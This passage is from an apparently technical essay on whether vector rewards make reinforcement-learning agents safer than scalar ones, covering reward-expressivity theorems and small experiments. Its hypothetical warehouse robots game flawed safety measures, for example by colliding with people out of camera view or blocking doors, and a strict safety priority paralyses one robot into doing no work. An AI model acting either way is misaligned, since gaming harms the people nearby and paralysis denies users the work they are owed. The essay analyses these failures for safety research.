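Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had reached a similar result a year earlier with an axiom that may be easier to accept. Their axiom, memorylessness, requires that what has already happened makes no difference to how someone compares possible futures. It leads to the same equation, except that the factor can be greater than 1, so a step can also make later rewards count for more. Getting the undiscounted sum takes a stronger condition. Bowling and colleagues prove that their fifth axiom covers both cases with suitable choices of the factor.

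A preference for balance between objectives can fail this test. Suppose again that the utility of a run is the smaller of its totals, and compare a future worth (0, 3) with one worth (1, 1). On their own, the first has a utility of 0 and the second a utility of 1, so the second is better. Put a step worth (3, 0) in front of both, and the totals become (3, 3) and (4, 1), with utilities of 3 and 1. The added step has reversed the preference, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do. This is why the smaller-total agent had to keep track of its totals.

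Adding memory fixes this failure. If each step's description includes the running totals, the latest step contains all the information needed to compute the reward. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting a designer, who may observe more than the agent does, compute the reward. They use the same fix for a risk-averse agent with a single objective, which also needs to know what it has already received to act well.

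The risk-averse agent shows that the number of objectives doesn't determine whether a scalar reward is enough. A designer with ten objectives can use one scalar reward if their preferences satisfy the axioms, and even a single objective may require added memory. The second premise of the safety argument therefore holds for a very large class of vector-reward agents, though some multi-objective goals, such as strict priorities, violate one of the first four axioms.

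The theorem takes the designer's preferences as given. A designer who doesn't know how to compare a collision with a late arrival can't find out by using the algorithm or by adding a second reward channel.

### Weights that support a given policy

The last construction covers SER, which the end-of-run reward could not, and it uses the simplest scalar reward, a fixed weighted sum. If the agent can choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the objectives with non-negative weights.

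This can be shown geometrically by plotting the average return of every available policy, with one axis for each objective. Random mixtures of policies fill in any dents in the shape these points form. A Pareto-optimal point lies on the edge of this shape, and no available point is better on every objective. With two objectives, one can therefore draw a straight line through that point with the whole shape on one side and every point that is better on both objectives on the other. With more objectives, the line becomes a flat surface.

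The slope of that line gives the weights. None of them can be negative, because with a negative weight, a large enough gain on that objective would move a point to the wrong side of the line. No available policy scores higher than the chosen one under these weights.

Under SER, this seems to apply to any agent that prefers more of every objective, since at least one of its best policies will be Pareto-optimal. A critic could say that fixed weights would have led to the same choice, however complicated the agent's scalarisation function is.

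But "among the best" can be a weak claim, as the running example shows. Under SER with the smaller average as the score, the best policy is the even coin flip between A and C, with an average of (5, 5). The coin flip maximises the weighted sum only when the weights are (0.5, 0.5), because any other weights put either A or C ahead. At those weights, A and C also score 5, so they tie with the coin flip.

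The weighted sum therefore gives A, which has no safety, the same score as the coin flip. It also scores A above B, by 5 to 4, whereas the original objective scores B above A, by 4 to 0. The reduction keeps the best policy only as one of several tied for first, and it loses the rest of the ranking. A standard algorithm that follows whichever action has the highest estimated value would settle on A or C, and a small error in its estimates could decide which. If it settled on A, the agent would run without any safety, and the weighted sum would not penalise it.

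The right weights also depend on the environment. Suppose a better sensor doubles C's safety score, so that C becomes (0, 20). The mixture that maximises the smaller average now follows A two-thirds of the time and C one-third, which gives about 6.7 on each objective. The only weights that make this mixture optimal are two-thirds on task and one-third on safety. With the old weights, A scores 5 and C scores 10, so the agent would always follow C and never finish a job. An agent that still maximised the smaller average would need new estimates of what each policy achieves, but no new instructions.

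Whoever found the new weights first had to know the returns of A and C and work out the best mixture, which was the original problem. A designer who doesn't yet know the answer would have to search for weights by trial and error, and Vamplew and colleagues warn that small changes in weights can have very uneven effects on what the agent does. In the original example, raising the weight on task from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the agent from C to A and lowers its safety score from 10 to 0.

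## Where the reduction fails, and whether the exceptions are safer

Some of the constructions above gave the agent extra memory. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate study what a scalar reward can do without it. They consider rules that rank policies by their average return on each objective, as SER does. They call a problem scalarisable if one Markov reward can replace the reward vector and preserve the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best, without changing the states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution or discount factor.

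### Only weighted sums pass the test

Skalse and Abate's first theorem is that if any Markov reward passes this test, so does some fixed weighted sum of the objectives. So a rule that ranks policies differently from every weighted sum has no scalar replacement.

The running example shows why, with A = (10, 0) and C = (0, 10) for task and safety. If a scalar reward gives A a value of a and C a value of c, an even coin flip between them averages (a + c)/2. That average is never greater than both a and c, so no scalar reward can rank the coin flip above both A and C. The max-min rule, which ranks policies by the smaller of their two averages, does rank it above both, because it scores the coin flip 5 and A and C 0 each.

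The general proof starts from the average number of times a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Multiplying each count by the reward for that action in that state and adding the results gives the policy's value, so the value is a linear function of the counts. This holds for the scalar reward and for each original objective. If two policies have the same average on every objective, a rule that depends only on those averages has to rank them equally, so the scalar reward has to give them equal values. A linear function that does this for every such pair can only be a weighted sum of the averages.

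In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people. Suppose a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's theorem, objectives take the place of the group's members.

They then apply their theorem to four common objectives and find that each is unscalarisable outside a few special cases:

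| Objective | How it ranks policies | When a scalar reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first objective, with the second used only to break exact ties | The other objectives never vary, or they rank policies in the same or the opposite order as the first |
| Max-min | By the smallest average | One objective is the smallest under every policy |
| Threshold-counting | By how many objectives reach their thresholds | No threshold separates any two policies |
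| Constrained | By the constrained objective until it reaches its threshold, then by the other one | Every policy meets the constraint, none exceeds it, or both objectives rank policies alike |

The coin flip also shows that no scalar reward can represent threshold-counting or constrained objectives. If the threshold is 4 for both task and safety, A and C each meet one threshold, while the coin flip averages (5, 5) and meets both. If the agent should maximise task while keeping average safety at 4 or more, the coin flip beats both A, which fails the constraint, and C, which meets it but gets nothing done.

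Showing that no weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic ordering takes a different argument. Suppose safety comes first. The coin flip averages 5 on task and 5 on safety, while a policy that follows B on about five runs in six and C on the rest averages about 3.3 on task and 5 on safety. Using C slightly more often raises the mixture's safety to 5.01. The lexicographic agent then prefers the mixture to the coin flip, even though it gives up about 1.7 units of task for 0.01 of safety. A weighted sum gives the same ranking only if safety has at least 167 times the weight of task. If the gain in safety is 0.0001, the ratio has to be nearly 16,700. Because the gain can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight gets every comparison right.

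### Risk aversion

The second theorem concerns a single objective. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank every sequence of states and actions in the same order, then the return under one reward is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant (an affine transformation).

A designer therefore can't adjust a Markov reward so that its return becomes the square root or logarithm of the old return, which are the usual ways to make an agent risk-averse. In Skalse and Abate's example, someone prefers a reliable 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A square root produces that preference, since the certain option scores about 2.2 and the gamble about 1.7. But the square root makes each further unit count for less, while a Markov reward for a given step is the same however much the agent has already collected.

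The condition on the discount factor comes from the method of proof. If each step pays 0 or 1 and the discount factor is at least 0.5, the possible returns fill an unbroken interval, much as binary digits can represent any number between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.4 there are gaps, because a run that starts with a 1 has a return of at least 1 and a run that starts with a 0 has a return of at most about 0.67. Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem also holds below 0.5, but this matters little because designers typically use 0.9 or more.

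Skalse and Abate also describe an exception. If the environment branches like a tree, so that only one path leads to each state, the current state reveals everything that has happened so far. A Markov reward can then produce any transformation of the return. They consider this exception unimportant, because the designer would have to know the environment in detail and the reward would fail in a different one. But it explains why their theorem is compatible with the end-of-run construction. That construction adds the running totals to the state, so the state records the part of the past that the reward depends on, as it does in a tree. The theorem does not cover this case, because their definition of scalarisable does not allow anything to be added to the state.

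### Goals about what the agent could do

Skalse and Abate's third theorem covers what they call modal tasks, which depend on what is possible as well as on what happens. One example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent must never make returning impossible, but it doesn't have to return.

For any one environment, a designer can list the states from which there is no way back and penalise the agent for entering them, but different states may be dangerous in another environment. Skalse and Abate prove that if a task depends on what is possible, no ordinary reward ranks policies correctly in every environment. Bowling and colleagues' scalar reward does carry over between environments, but they assume that people's preferences are about histories, and two agents can have the same history even though only one of them could have turned back.

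Modal tasks matter for safety because much research on side effects aims to keep options open. Skalse and Abate add that an agent trained in a simulator may be safer if it learns to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one, since the simulator may understate the danger. But modal tasks don't require vector rewards, because the reward can be a single number, provided the number depends on what the environment allows.

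### One policy or the whole ranking

These results may seem to conflict with another of Skalse and Abate's observations, that every deterministic, stationary policy is optimal for some Markov reward. One such reward gives the agent 0 whenever it does what the policy would do and −1 whenever it does anything else.

A designer could use this to make B the best policy in the running example by setting the reward to 0 for following B and −1 for following A or C. But the designer would first have to know that B was the right answer, and the reward would not help if the options changed. It would also penalize every departure from B equally, so an agent that failed to follow B would have no reason to avoid the departures that endanger people.

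Skalse and Abate also work out which sets of policies can be the optimal ones. Each state must have a list of permitted actions, and the set must contain exactly the policies that always pick from those lists. A Markov reward therefore cannot express "always go in the same direction". If "always go left" and "always go right" are both optimal, then left and right are both permitted in every state, so zigzagging is optimal too. A Markov reward also cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be optimal too. For the same reason, the even coin flip between A and C cannot be the only optimal policy.

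The second premise of the safety argument, that some scalar reward ranks all policies as the vector-reward agent does, is therefore false for some common multi-objective rules if the state has to stay as it is. Changing the state or the training procedure rescues some of them:

| Goal | What goes wrong | Repair | What the repair keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion, or the smaller total on each run (ESR) | The value of a step depends on earlier rewards | Add the totals to the state | The whole ranking |
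| Objectives with different discount factors | The right weights change over time | Add one number per objective to the state | The whole ranking |
| Always go in the same direction | The value of an action depends on earlier actions | Add the first direction to the state | The set of acceptable policies |
| Highest smaller average (SER) | Breaks independence | Change the reward during training | The best policy |
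| Constraint on an average | Breaks independence and continuity | Change the reward during training | The best policy |
| Number of thresholds met on average | Breaks independence | Solve a constrained problem for each set of thresholds | The best policy |
| Strict priority | Breaks continuity | Put a very large weight on the top objective | The best policy in one finite environment |
| No verdict between some options | Breaks completeness | None | Nothing |

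### Repairs that add to the state

The goals in the first three rows satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but violate the fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues added, so a scalar reward can express them only if it has memory.

The row about discount factors comes from *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023). In its example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two values gives 1.00 for playing forever, 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing one day and then working, and 3.18 for playing two days and then working. The best plan is therefore to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again,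 and it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no Markov combination of the objectives avoids this in general if their discount factors can differ. His fix multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. With these weights, working from then on scores 2.70 and playing one more day first scores 2.68, so the agent starts work. If the discount factors are equal, the weights keep the same ratio and an ordinary weighted sum is enough.

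The example applies to safety wherever the benefits of a task come quickly and the harm builds up slowly. An agent with separate objectives for the two can put off precautions forever, even while planning each day to take them tomorrow. Pitis points out that the repair also has a drawback, since the agent's preferences on the first day then determine everything it does later.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by Abel, Dabney and colleagues, had already shown that some tasks have no Markov reward. It also gives efficient algorithms that check whether a task has one and, if so, construct it. Bowling and colleagues sort the paper's counterexamples into two types. In the first, the agent must take different actions in two states. A Markov reward can express this task once the state includes the earlier action. In the second, a designer accepts only policies that would take a particular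 action in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate two policies that produce the same behaviour, and Bowling and colleagues rule out preferences between such policies by assumption. A designer might still care about the difference if the environment could later change so that the agent reaches that state.

### Repairs that change the reward during training

No fixed scalar reward singles out the even coin flip between A and C, but a changing one can lead to it. Suppose that training proceeds in rounds and each round rewards whichever objective is behind so far:

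1. The first round rewards task, so the agent learns A. The average so far is (10, 0).
2. Safety is behind, so the second round rewards safety and the agent learns C. The average is now (5, 5).
3. Later rounds alternate between A and C, and the average settles at (5, 5).

The finished agent picks at random from the policies it learned. Each round is an ordinary scalar problem that standard algorithms can solve. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) develops the general method, treating training as a game between a player that learns a policy and a player that sets the reward. The method covers any goal that is a concave function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, including the smaller of two averages. It also handles constraints on averages. For a safety constraint, the second player raises the weight on safety when average safety is below the required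 level and lowers it when average safety is above that level.

This method finds the best policy but doesn't give a scalar reward that ranks all the others. The designer's choice of which policy to deploy also matters, because the agent from the last round alone would follow either A or C, and A has no safety.

Skalse and Abate suggest a more direct approach for rules that are smooth functions of the averages. Their algorithm estimates how a small change to the policy would affect each average, and therefore the combined score, then adjusts the policy to raise that score. The smaller of two averages isn't a smooth function, but they give a close approximation that is. An agent can therefore learn some unscalarisable objectives.

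### A constraint that breaks two axioms

Bowling and colleagues use a small example to show that a constraint on an average violates the axioms. An agent moves twice, each time left (L) or right (R). It should maximise its average reward on one objective while keeping its average reward on a second at zero or above.

| History | Main reward | Constrained reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
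| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent prefers an even chance of RL or RR to LL for certain. The gamble averages 0.5 on the main reward and is allowed because it averages 0 on the constrained one. LL is ruled out because it averages −1 on the constrained reward.

Suppose each option is now mixed half and half with RR. The gamble becomes a quarter RL and three quarters RR, which averages 0.25 on the main reward and 0.5 on the constrained one. LL becomes half LL and half RR, which averages 0.5 and 0. Both mixtures are allowed, so the agent prefers the one with LL for its higher main reward. Mixing the same third option into both has reversed the agent's preference, which independence forbids. The reversal happens because the extra RR runs give the agent room to break the limit on other runs, and the mixture with LL uses all of it.

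The same histories break continuity. An even chance of RL or RR is better than an even chance of LR or RR, because both are allowed and the first has more main reward. Both are better than LL. Continuity therefore requires some mixture of the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one. But the best option only just meets the constraint, so even a tiny chance of LL breaks it and makes the mixture worse than the middle option. With no chance of LL, the mixture is better than the middle option. There is no point in between. (Bowling and colleagues name RR as the worst option here, but RR meets the constraint in their own table, and the argument works with LL.)

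Shuwa Miura reached a more favourable conclusion about constraints in 2022, proving that they can express every task that a Markov reward can, and some others. According to Skalse and Abate, Miura describes a task by listing some policies as good and others as bad. Constraints express the task if every good policy satisfies them and no bad one does, and a Markov reward expresses it if every good policy is optimal and no bad one is. Bowling and colleagues accept the result but note that expressing the extra tasks requires breaking at least one axiom.

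Vectors are only one way to go beyond Markov rewards. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an agent's objective by the policy orderings that each can produce. Three of these are rewards with a small memory attached, long-run average rewards, and formulas in temporal logic, which describe conditions such as "eventually" and "always". Each of the three can express a task that the other two can't. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no method is both the most expressive and easy to optimise.

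### Whether the exceptions are safer

According to the safety argument, every consistent vector-reward agent has an equally safe scalar counterpart. That argument does not apply to agents that break the axioms, so whether they are safer remains open. Skalse and Abate's theorems can't show whether they are, because the theorems concern only what a reward can express.

Of the exceptions, a lexicographic ordering that puts safety first has the clearest appeal. If good conduct has strict priority, the pebble agent won't commit a violation for any number of pebbles. A scalar agent can match this in any one finite environment, because such an environment has finitely many deterministic policies and a large enough weight on conduct makes the same policy best. But the weight needed depends on how many pebbles a violation could bring in, which the designer may not know, whereas a strict priority needs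 no such estimate.

Yet an agent that puts safety first still maximises a scalar, its safety reward. In the running example it always follows C and never finishes a job. Such a warehouse robot might stand in a corner, because every parcel it moves brings a slight risk of bumping into someone. The task would affect the agent's choice only between policies that tie exactly on safety, and learned estimates of safety almost never tie.

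The robot might also do something worse than stand still, such as blocking the doors to keep people away. This could score better than waiting in the corner if its safety reward penalises it each time someone comes near. Under strict priority, the robot maximises this flawed measure however many parcels go undelivered, so the danger of maximising one number now comes from the safety measure instead of the task.

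Thresholds reduce both problems. Suppose safety takes priority only until its average reaches 4, and task reward matters after that. Once the agent reaches the threshold, it no longer gains from blocking doors, and it gets some work done. But if it can't reach the threshold, it still maximises safety, however much task reward it loses.

A threshold on the average also permits very unsafe runs. In the running example, the best policy follows A on 60% of runs and C on 40%, for an average of (6, 4). It meets the safety threshold of 4 exactly, but it scores zero on safety whenever it follows A. If every run must meet the threshold, A is not allowed and the best policy is B, which scores 4 on safety each time.

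A scalar reward can express this safer version. At the end of each run, the designer gives the agent a reward equal to its task total if safety reached 4, and a reward of, say, −100 if it didn't. This is an ESR objective, so the end-of-run construction preserves its whole ranking. In this case, the objective that can't be reduced to a scalar reward is the more dangerous one.

The penalty does let the agent trade violations for task reward. With a penalty of 100, the agent will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation for any gain above 0.1 units of task reward. To rule out such trades entirely, a designer has to make the agent minimise the chance of a violation before anything else, which is a strict priority again and can paralyse the agent. Capping the chance at 1% is a constraint on an average, because the chance of a violation is the average of a variable that is 1 in runs with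 a violation and 0 in other runs.

Breaking independence can also make an agent's behaviour depend on when it reconsiders. Suppose an agent that maximises the smaller average tosses its coin, and it lands on A. If the agent then rescores its options, A scores 0, B scores 4 and another toss scores 5, so it tosses again. It will do the same after every toss and never start work. To avoid this, it has to commit in advance to following the result, even though it will then rank another toss higher. To predict the agent, an overseer would need to know its ranking, its commitments and when it made them.

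### Agents that leave some options unranked

An agent might also have no preference between some options, which is different from finding them equally good. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as virtues that people may be unable to compare, and note that Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962. An agent that ranks policies only by Pareto dominance has incomplete preferences, since it can't rank A, B and C. Such an agent might be easier to correct, because it has no reason to resist if people move it from A to B. The usual objection is that others can exploit it with a money pump. Suppose it has A = (10, 0) and someone offers C = (0, 10) in exchange. It prefers neither, so it may accept. It may then trade C for (9, 0), since it can't rank those two either, and end up with something strictly worse than A. More such trades could take away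 the rest.

The standard reply is that the agent may accept these trades but doesn't have to. It can follow a rule never to take an option that is worse than one it has already given up. Having given up A, it would refuse (9, 0) and keep C. The rule stops the pump, but the agent has to remember its past options, and as the list of refused options grows, its choices become more like those of an agent with a complete ranking. The rule also doesn't determine what to choose at the start. The agent may pick A, which has no safety, because A is Pareto-optimal among the three policies. To exclude A, a designer has to add a minimum level of safety or a preference for balance, and the agent is safer because of that addition.

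## What equivalence does and does not show about safety

Many vector-reward agents have an exact scalar counterpart that behaves identically, so for these agents the vector adds no safety. For example, a warehouse robot that receives separate task and safety rewards and maximises the smaller total on each run follows B. Its scalar counterpart, which receives only that smaller total at the end of the run, also follows B.

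If the vector-reward robot is safe, so is its scalar counterpart, so a scalar maximiser can be safe. Critics of vector rewards therefore can't call the robot a scalar maximiser and conclude that it shares the dangers of the paperclip maximiser. Supporters can't blame those dangers on scalar rewards either, because the dangers come from the function that the agent maximises. The pebble agent ruins coastlines because its reward counts only pebbles, and it would do the same if the pebble count were one entry in a vector and the agent gave the other entries no weight.

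A vector-reward agent that is no safer than its exact scalar counterpart may still be safer than the agent the designer would otherwise have built. Without separate rewards, the designer might have added the task and safety rewards with equal weights, and the robot would have followed A or C. Similarly, any Python program can be rewritten in machine code that does the same thing, but that doesn't show that programmers make as few mistakes in machine code. A proof of equivalence can't settle whether designers make fewer mistakes with vector rewards.

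### What being a maximiser predicts

Almost any agent can be described as maximising some scalar, so calling it a scalar maximiser predicts very little. This point comes from a debate about coherence arguments, which hold that an agent should make choices that fit expected utility theory, because otherwise some other strategy would never do worse and would certainly do better in at least one situation. Some people concluded from these arguments that advanced AI will be goal-directed. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

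Shah rejects that conclusion in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, he argues that whatever an agent has done, some utility function rates that history above every other. Coherence is therefore consistent with any behaviour, including behaviour that serves no goal.

Such a function is easy to construct. Skalse and Abate's reward of 0 for following a policy and −1 for departing from it also works when the policy depends on the whole history. Suppose a faulty robot spins on the spot all day. Under this kind of reward, spinning scores 0 and any other behaviour scores less, so the robot is a perfect maximiser, although nobody would say it is trying to achieve anything. Nobody could have used the reward to predict the spinning, because writing it down requires already knowing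 what the robot does.

The safety argument has the same weakness. Its second premise covers a huge range of agents because it allows a utility function over entire histories. In this sense, a factory system that refers every difficult decision to a person maximises some scalar reward, and so does one that never consults anyone. Knowing that an agent maximises a scalar reward therefore doesn't help an overseer tell which kind of system it is.

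Shah agrees that nobody would build an agent with a utility function as odd as the spinning robot's. But he says this is a fact about the people who build agents, and coherence arguments alone can't establish it.

Grace argues that coherence still pushes agents towards goals. Suppose a robot accepts a two-minute delay to avoid a small collision risk in one aisle, but refuses a one-minute delay to avoid an equal risk in the next. Reversing both choices would save a minute at the same total risk. The robot, or whoever maintains it, has a reason to make that change, and afterwards the robot pursues speed and safety more effectively. However, this reason exists only because the robot already cared about delay and risk. The spinning robot's choices are already consistent, so coherence gives no reason to change them.

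*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness. Simplicity is one candidate. "Maximise the number of pebbles" is a short description that predicts much of what an agent will do in situations where nobody has observed it. The spinning robot's reward is at least as long as a description of its policy and predicts nothing more. An agent with limited memory can't store a separate response to every possible history, so a capable agent probably follows more compact rules. A short utility function may describe some of those rules well.

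This is the best reply to Shah because it explains why people worry about some maximisers and not others, but it doesn't help the critics of vector rewards. "Maximise the smaller of the two totals" is about as short as "maximise the number of pebbles", yet they lead to very different behaviour. To predict what an agent will do, an overseer has to know which function it maximises.

### What critics of vector rewards can still claim

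The critics are right that a vector reward does not guarantee safety on its own, since an agent can receive ten safety signals and give them all a weight of zero. A developer who cites separate reward channels as a safety measure still has to explain how the agent combines them and show that the combination leads to safe choices.

The critics can also demand a fair comparison. To isolate the effect of the vector, an experiment needs two agents with the same objectives and scalarisation function, one receiving the vector and the other receiving the scalar reward constructed from it. If the reduction is exact, the agents will score equally well when both reach their best policies, so any difference in their scores has to come from training.

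### When training stops short of the best policy

Some reductions keep only the best policy, and a trained agent may not find it. Suppose two rewards score three policies as follows:

| Policy | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful | 9 | 2 |
| Harmless | 2 | 9 |

The two rewards have the same best policy. Suppose training finds it four times out of five and otherwise settles on the runner-up. The average score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8 under both rewards, so a designer who looks only at scores can't tell the rewards apart. But only the first reward's runner-up is harmful, so training on that reward produces a harmful agent one time in five.

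The two rewards also lead to different behavior during training. Agents have to try options that look worse than the best one, and a common method chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score. With the scores above, the agent would try the harmful policy about 27% of the time under the first reward and about 0.02% of the time under the second.

A reduction that keeps the whole ranking rules out this example, but a ranking doesn't determine the size of the gaps between scores. Scores of 10 for the best policy, 9 for the harmless one and 8.9 for the harmful one give the same order as scores of 10, 9 and −100. If training fails to find the best policy, a small error in estimating the first set of scores can put the harmful policy ahead of the harmless one.

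The end-of-run reward for ESR also preserves the gaps, but it can give the agent less to learn from. Suppose the robot's task total is 3, and a near miss lowers its safety total from 8 to 4. The smaller total is still 3, so the scalar reward doesn't change. Spreading the reward over the run doesn't help, because the step with the near miss still gets zero. An agent that learns a separate estimate for each objective, as Smith and colleagues propose, can record the loss of 4 on safety immediately. The scalar agent starts to learn the effect of a near miss only after the robot improves at its task. If the task total rises to 6, for example, a near miss makes safety the smaller total and so lowers the reward.

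Separate estimates can also introduce errors. The outcomes (10, 4) and (4, 10) both have a smaller entry of 4, so an agent that maximises the smaller total on each run is indifferent between them. If it picks each half the time, its average estimate of what follows is (7, 7), and it may value the situation at 7 although every run scores 4. It could then choose this situation over a reliable (5, 5), which is better.

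An agent that is cautious about its total reward may still be overconfident about safety. Many learning algorithms train several estimators and use the lowest estimate to avoid being too optimistic. Suppose one estimator predicts (8, 2) for task and safety, and another predicts (3, 6). The agent uses the second because its total is lower, 9 rather than 10, even though its safety estimate is higher. Taking the lowest estimate for each objective instead gives (3, 2), which is cautious about safety but may make the agent avoid useful actions.

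### Errors in the reward itself

All of this assumes that the rewards measure the right things. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) warns that a learned approximation of the true reward might overlook side effects or encourage an agent to seek power. An exact reduction to a scalar reproduces such errors. If the robot's safety reward counts only collisions that a camera records, both the vector-reward robot and its scalar counterpart can gain reward by taking a faster route where they bump into people outside the camera's view.

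But the form of the reward might affect how many errors people make when writing it. Vamplew and colleagues expect fewer errors with vectors because they find a vector reward and a utility function more intuitive to define than a complicated scalar reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes an error that could affect either form. Reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to something else. For example, a designer might reward a robot for moving slowly, although slowness matters only because it prevents injuries. The robot could earn that reward by moving slowly into someone's path. Giving slowness its own entry in a vector wouldn't correct the mistake, and a longer list of objectives gives designers more opportunities to make it.

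Answering this question requires evidence about how people write rewards in practice. In *Mitigating reward misspecification in reinforcement learning*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley sought funding for a six-month pilot study using an existing set of reward specifications from Booth and colleagues. With full funding, they planned to spend another six months collecting specifications for a more complex problem.

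### Experiments with low-impact agents

*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale, Dazeley and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches in small simulated worlds. Its agents receive a primary reward for completing a task and a separate reward for limiting their impact on the environment. The impact reward is potential-based, meaning it depends on changes in how far the environment is from its original condition. For example, an agent loses a point when it opens a door and gets the point back when it closes the door.

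There are four tasks, each on a small grid:

- **Breakable Bottles:** The agent delivers two bottles. If it carries both at once, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each square along the way, and a dropped bottle breaks.
- **Unbreakable Bottles:** The task is the same, but the agent can pick up a bottle that it has dropped.
- **Sokoban:** A box blocks the agent's way. Pushing it into a corner is quick but irreversible, while pushing it aside takes longer and can be undone.
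- **Doors:** The agent can take a long corridor or a shortcut through two doors, which it should close behind it.

A hidden performance score includes penalties for lasting damage, such as broken bottles, doors left open or a box left against a wall. The agent never sees this score, so the score can be used to check whether the two rewards led to the behaviour the designers wanted.

One agent in the 2021 paper is thresholded. It first tries to keep its impact reward above a fixed level, then maximises the primary reward among the options that do so. It could find policies that balanced the two objectives, but it sometimes froze during training because, while it was still taking many random actions, every way of finishing the task looked too risky.

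Later researchers reran the four tasks with this agent and with one that used a fixed weighted sum. The weighted-sum agent kept separate estimates internally, but its fixed weights give it the same optimal policies as a scalar agent. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then completed 100 test episodes, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure 100 times. The average hidden scores after training were:

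| Task | Thresholded | Equal weights | Impact reward × 10 | Impact reward × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 36.00 | 27.42 | 35.75 | 36.00 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 43.63 | 43.70 | 43.70 | 43.62 |
| Sokoban | 40.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 | 40.00 |
| Doors | 43.00 | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |

The last two columns show the weighted-sum agent with a larger impact reward. With equal weights, it did much worse than the thresholded agent on every task except Unbreakable Bottles, where the agent can repair its mistakes. With the impact reward multiplied by 100, it matched the thresholded agent almost exactly on all four tasks. Its average scores during training were also slightly higher on three tasks and clearly higher on Breakable Bottles (6.05 against 1.81).

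In the Doors task, whether the agent closes the doors depends on the weight given to the impact reward. Leaving the doors open earns a primary reward of 45 and an impact reward of −1, while closing them earns 43 and 0. With equal weights, the totals are 44 and 43, so the agent leaves the doors open. Multiplying the impact reward by 10 changes the totals to 35 and 43, so the agent closes them. Any weight above 2 would have the same effect, but a designer has to know the length of both routes to work that out.

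The thresholded agent also needs tuning, and its designers had already tuned its threshold for these tasks. When the later researchers divided the impact reward by 10, the agent left the doors open and pushed the box into the corner. When they multiplied that reward by 100, the agent's score on Unbreakable Bottles fell to 37.80, compared with 43.62 for the weighted sum.

Changing the scale of the primary reward produced the opposite pattern. The thresholded agent's scores barely changed when the primary reward was 100 times smaller or larger, but the weighted-sum agent's score on Breakable Bottles fell from 36.00 at the smallest scale to 16.25 at the largest. The thresholded agent is therefore the better choice when designers know how much a violation will change the impact reward but can't predict how much an agent might gain from committing one.

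These results partly support Vamplew and colleagues' report that single-objective agents were harder to tune. They also show that a weighted sum could match the thresholded agent on these four tasks once someone had found a good weight. They don't isolate the effect of receiving a vector, because both agents in the rerun kept separate estimates for each objective and differed in how they combined the objectives.

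The experiments are early and very small. The agents store their estimates in tables and face only a few objects and possible routes. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a more recent comparative study, also uses discrete environments. Results from such environments may not hold for agents that run on large neural networks and meet situations unlike any in their training.

### Whether a trained agent pursues its reward

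Both sides usually assume that a trained agent tries to maximise its reward. The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, an agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimiser if it reliably chose the reward over the pizza when it could have only one. Turner argues that training won't generally produce such agents, because it uses reward to change the agent, and reward need not become the agent's goal.

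REINFORCE, a simple training algorithm, shows how this can happen. After a run with return G, it changes the agent's parameters for each action a that the agent took in state s:

change in parameters ∝ G × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction that makes the action more likely, and G determines how far to move in that direction. Actions that precede high returns become more common. The formula does not require the agent to represent G or care about it.

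Two robots can earn equal rewards in training and still behave differently afterwards. For example, a warehouse robot penalised for bumping into people might learn to stop whenever it sees a standing human shape, which would earn a high safety reward in training but fail when someone crouches behind a trolley. A second robot with an equivalent reward might learn to stop for anything warm. The safety argument's third premise is that an agent maximising the equivalent scalar reward would behave in the same way as one with the vector reward. This may be true of ideal maximisers, but it need not hold for trained robots.

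Critics can also draw a new argument from Turner's view, because some vector rewards change an agent in the same way as a scalar reward. If the weights are fixed, computing one update from the weighted sum of the returns has the same effect as computing an update for each objective and taking the weighted sum of the updates. If everything else about training is the same, the two methods produce the same agent, whatever it ends up pursuing.

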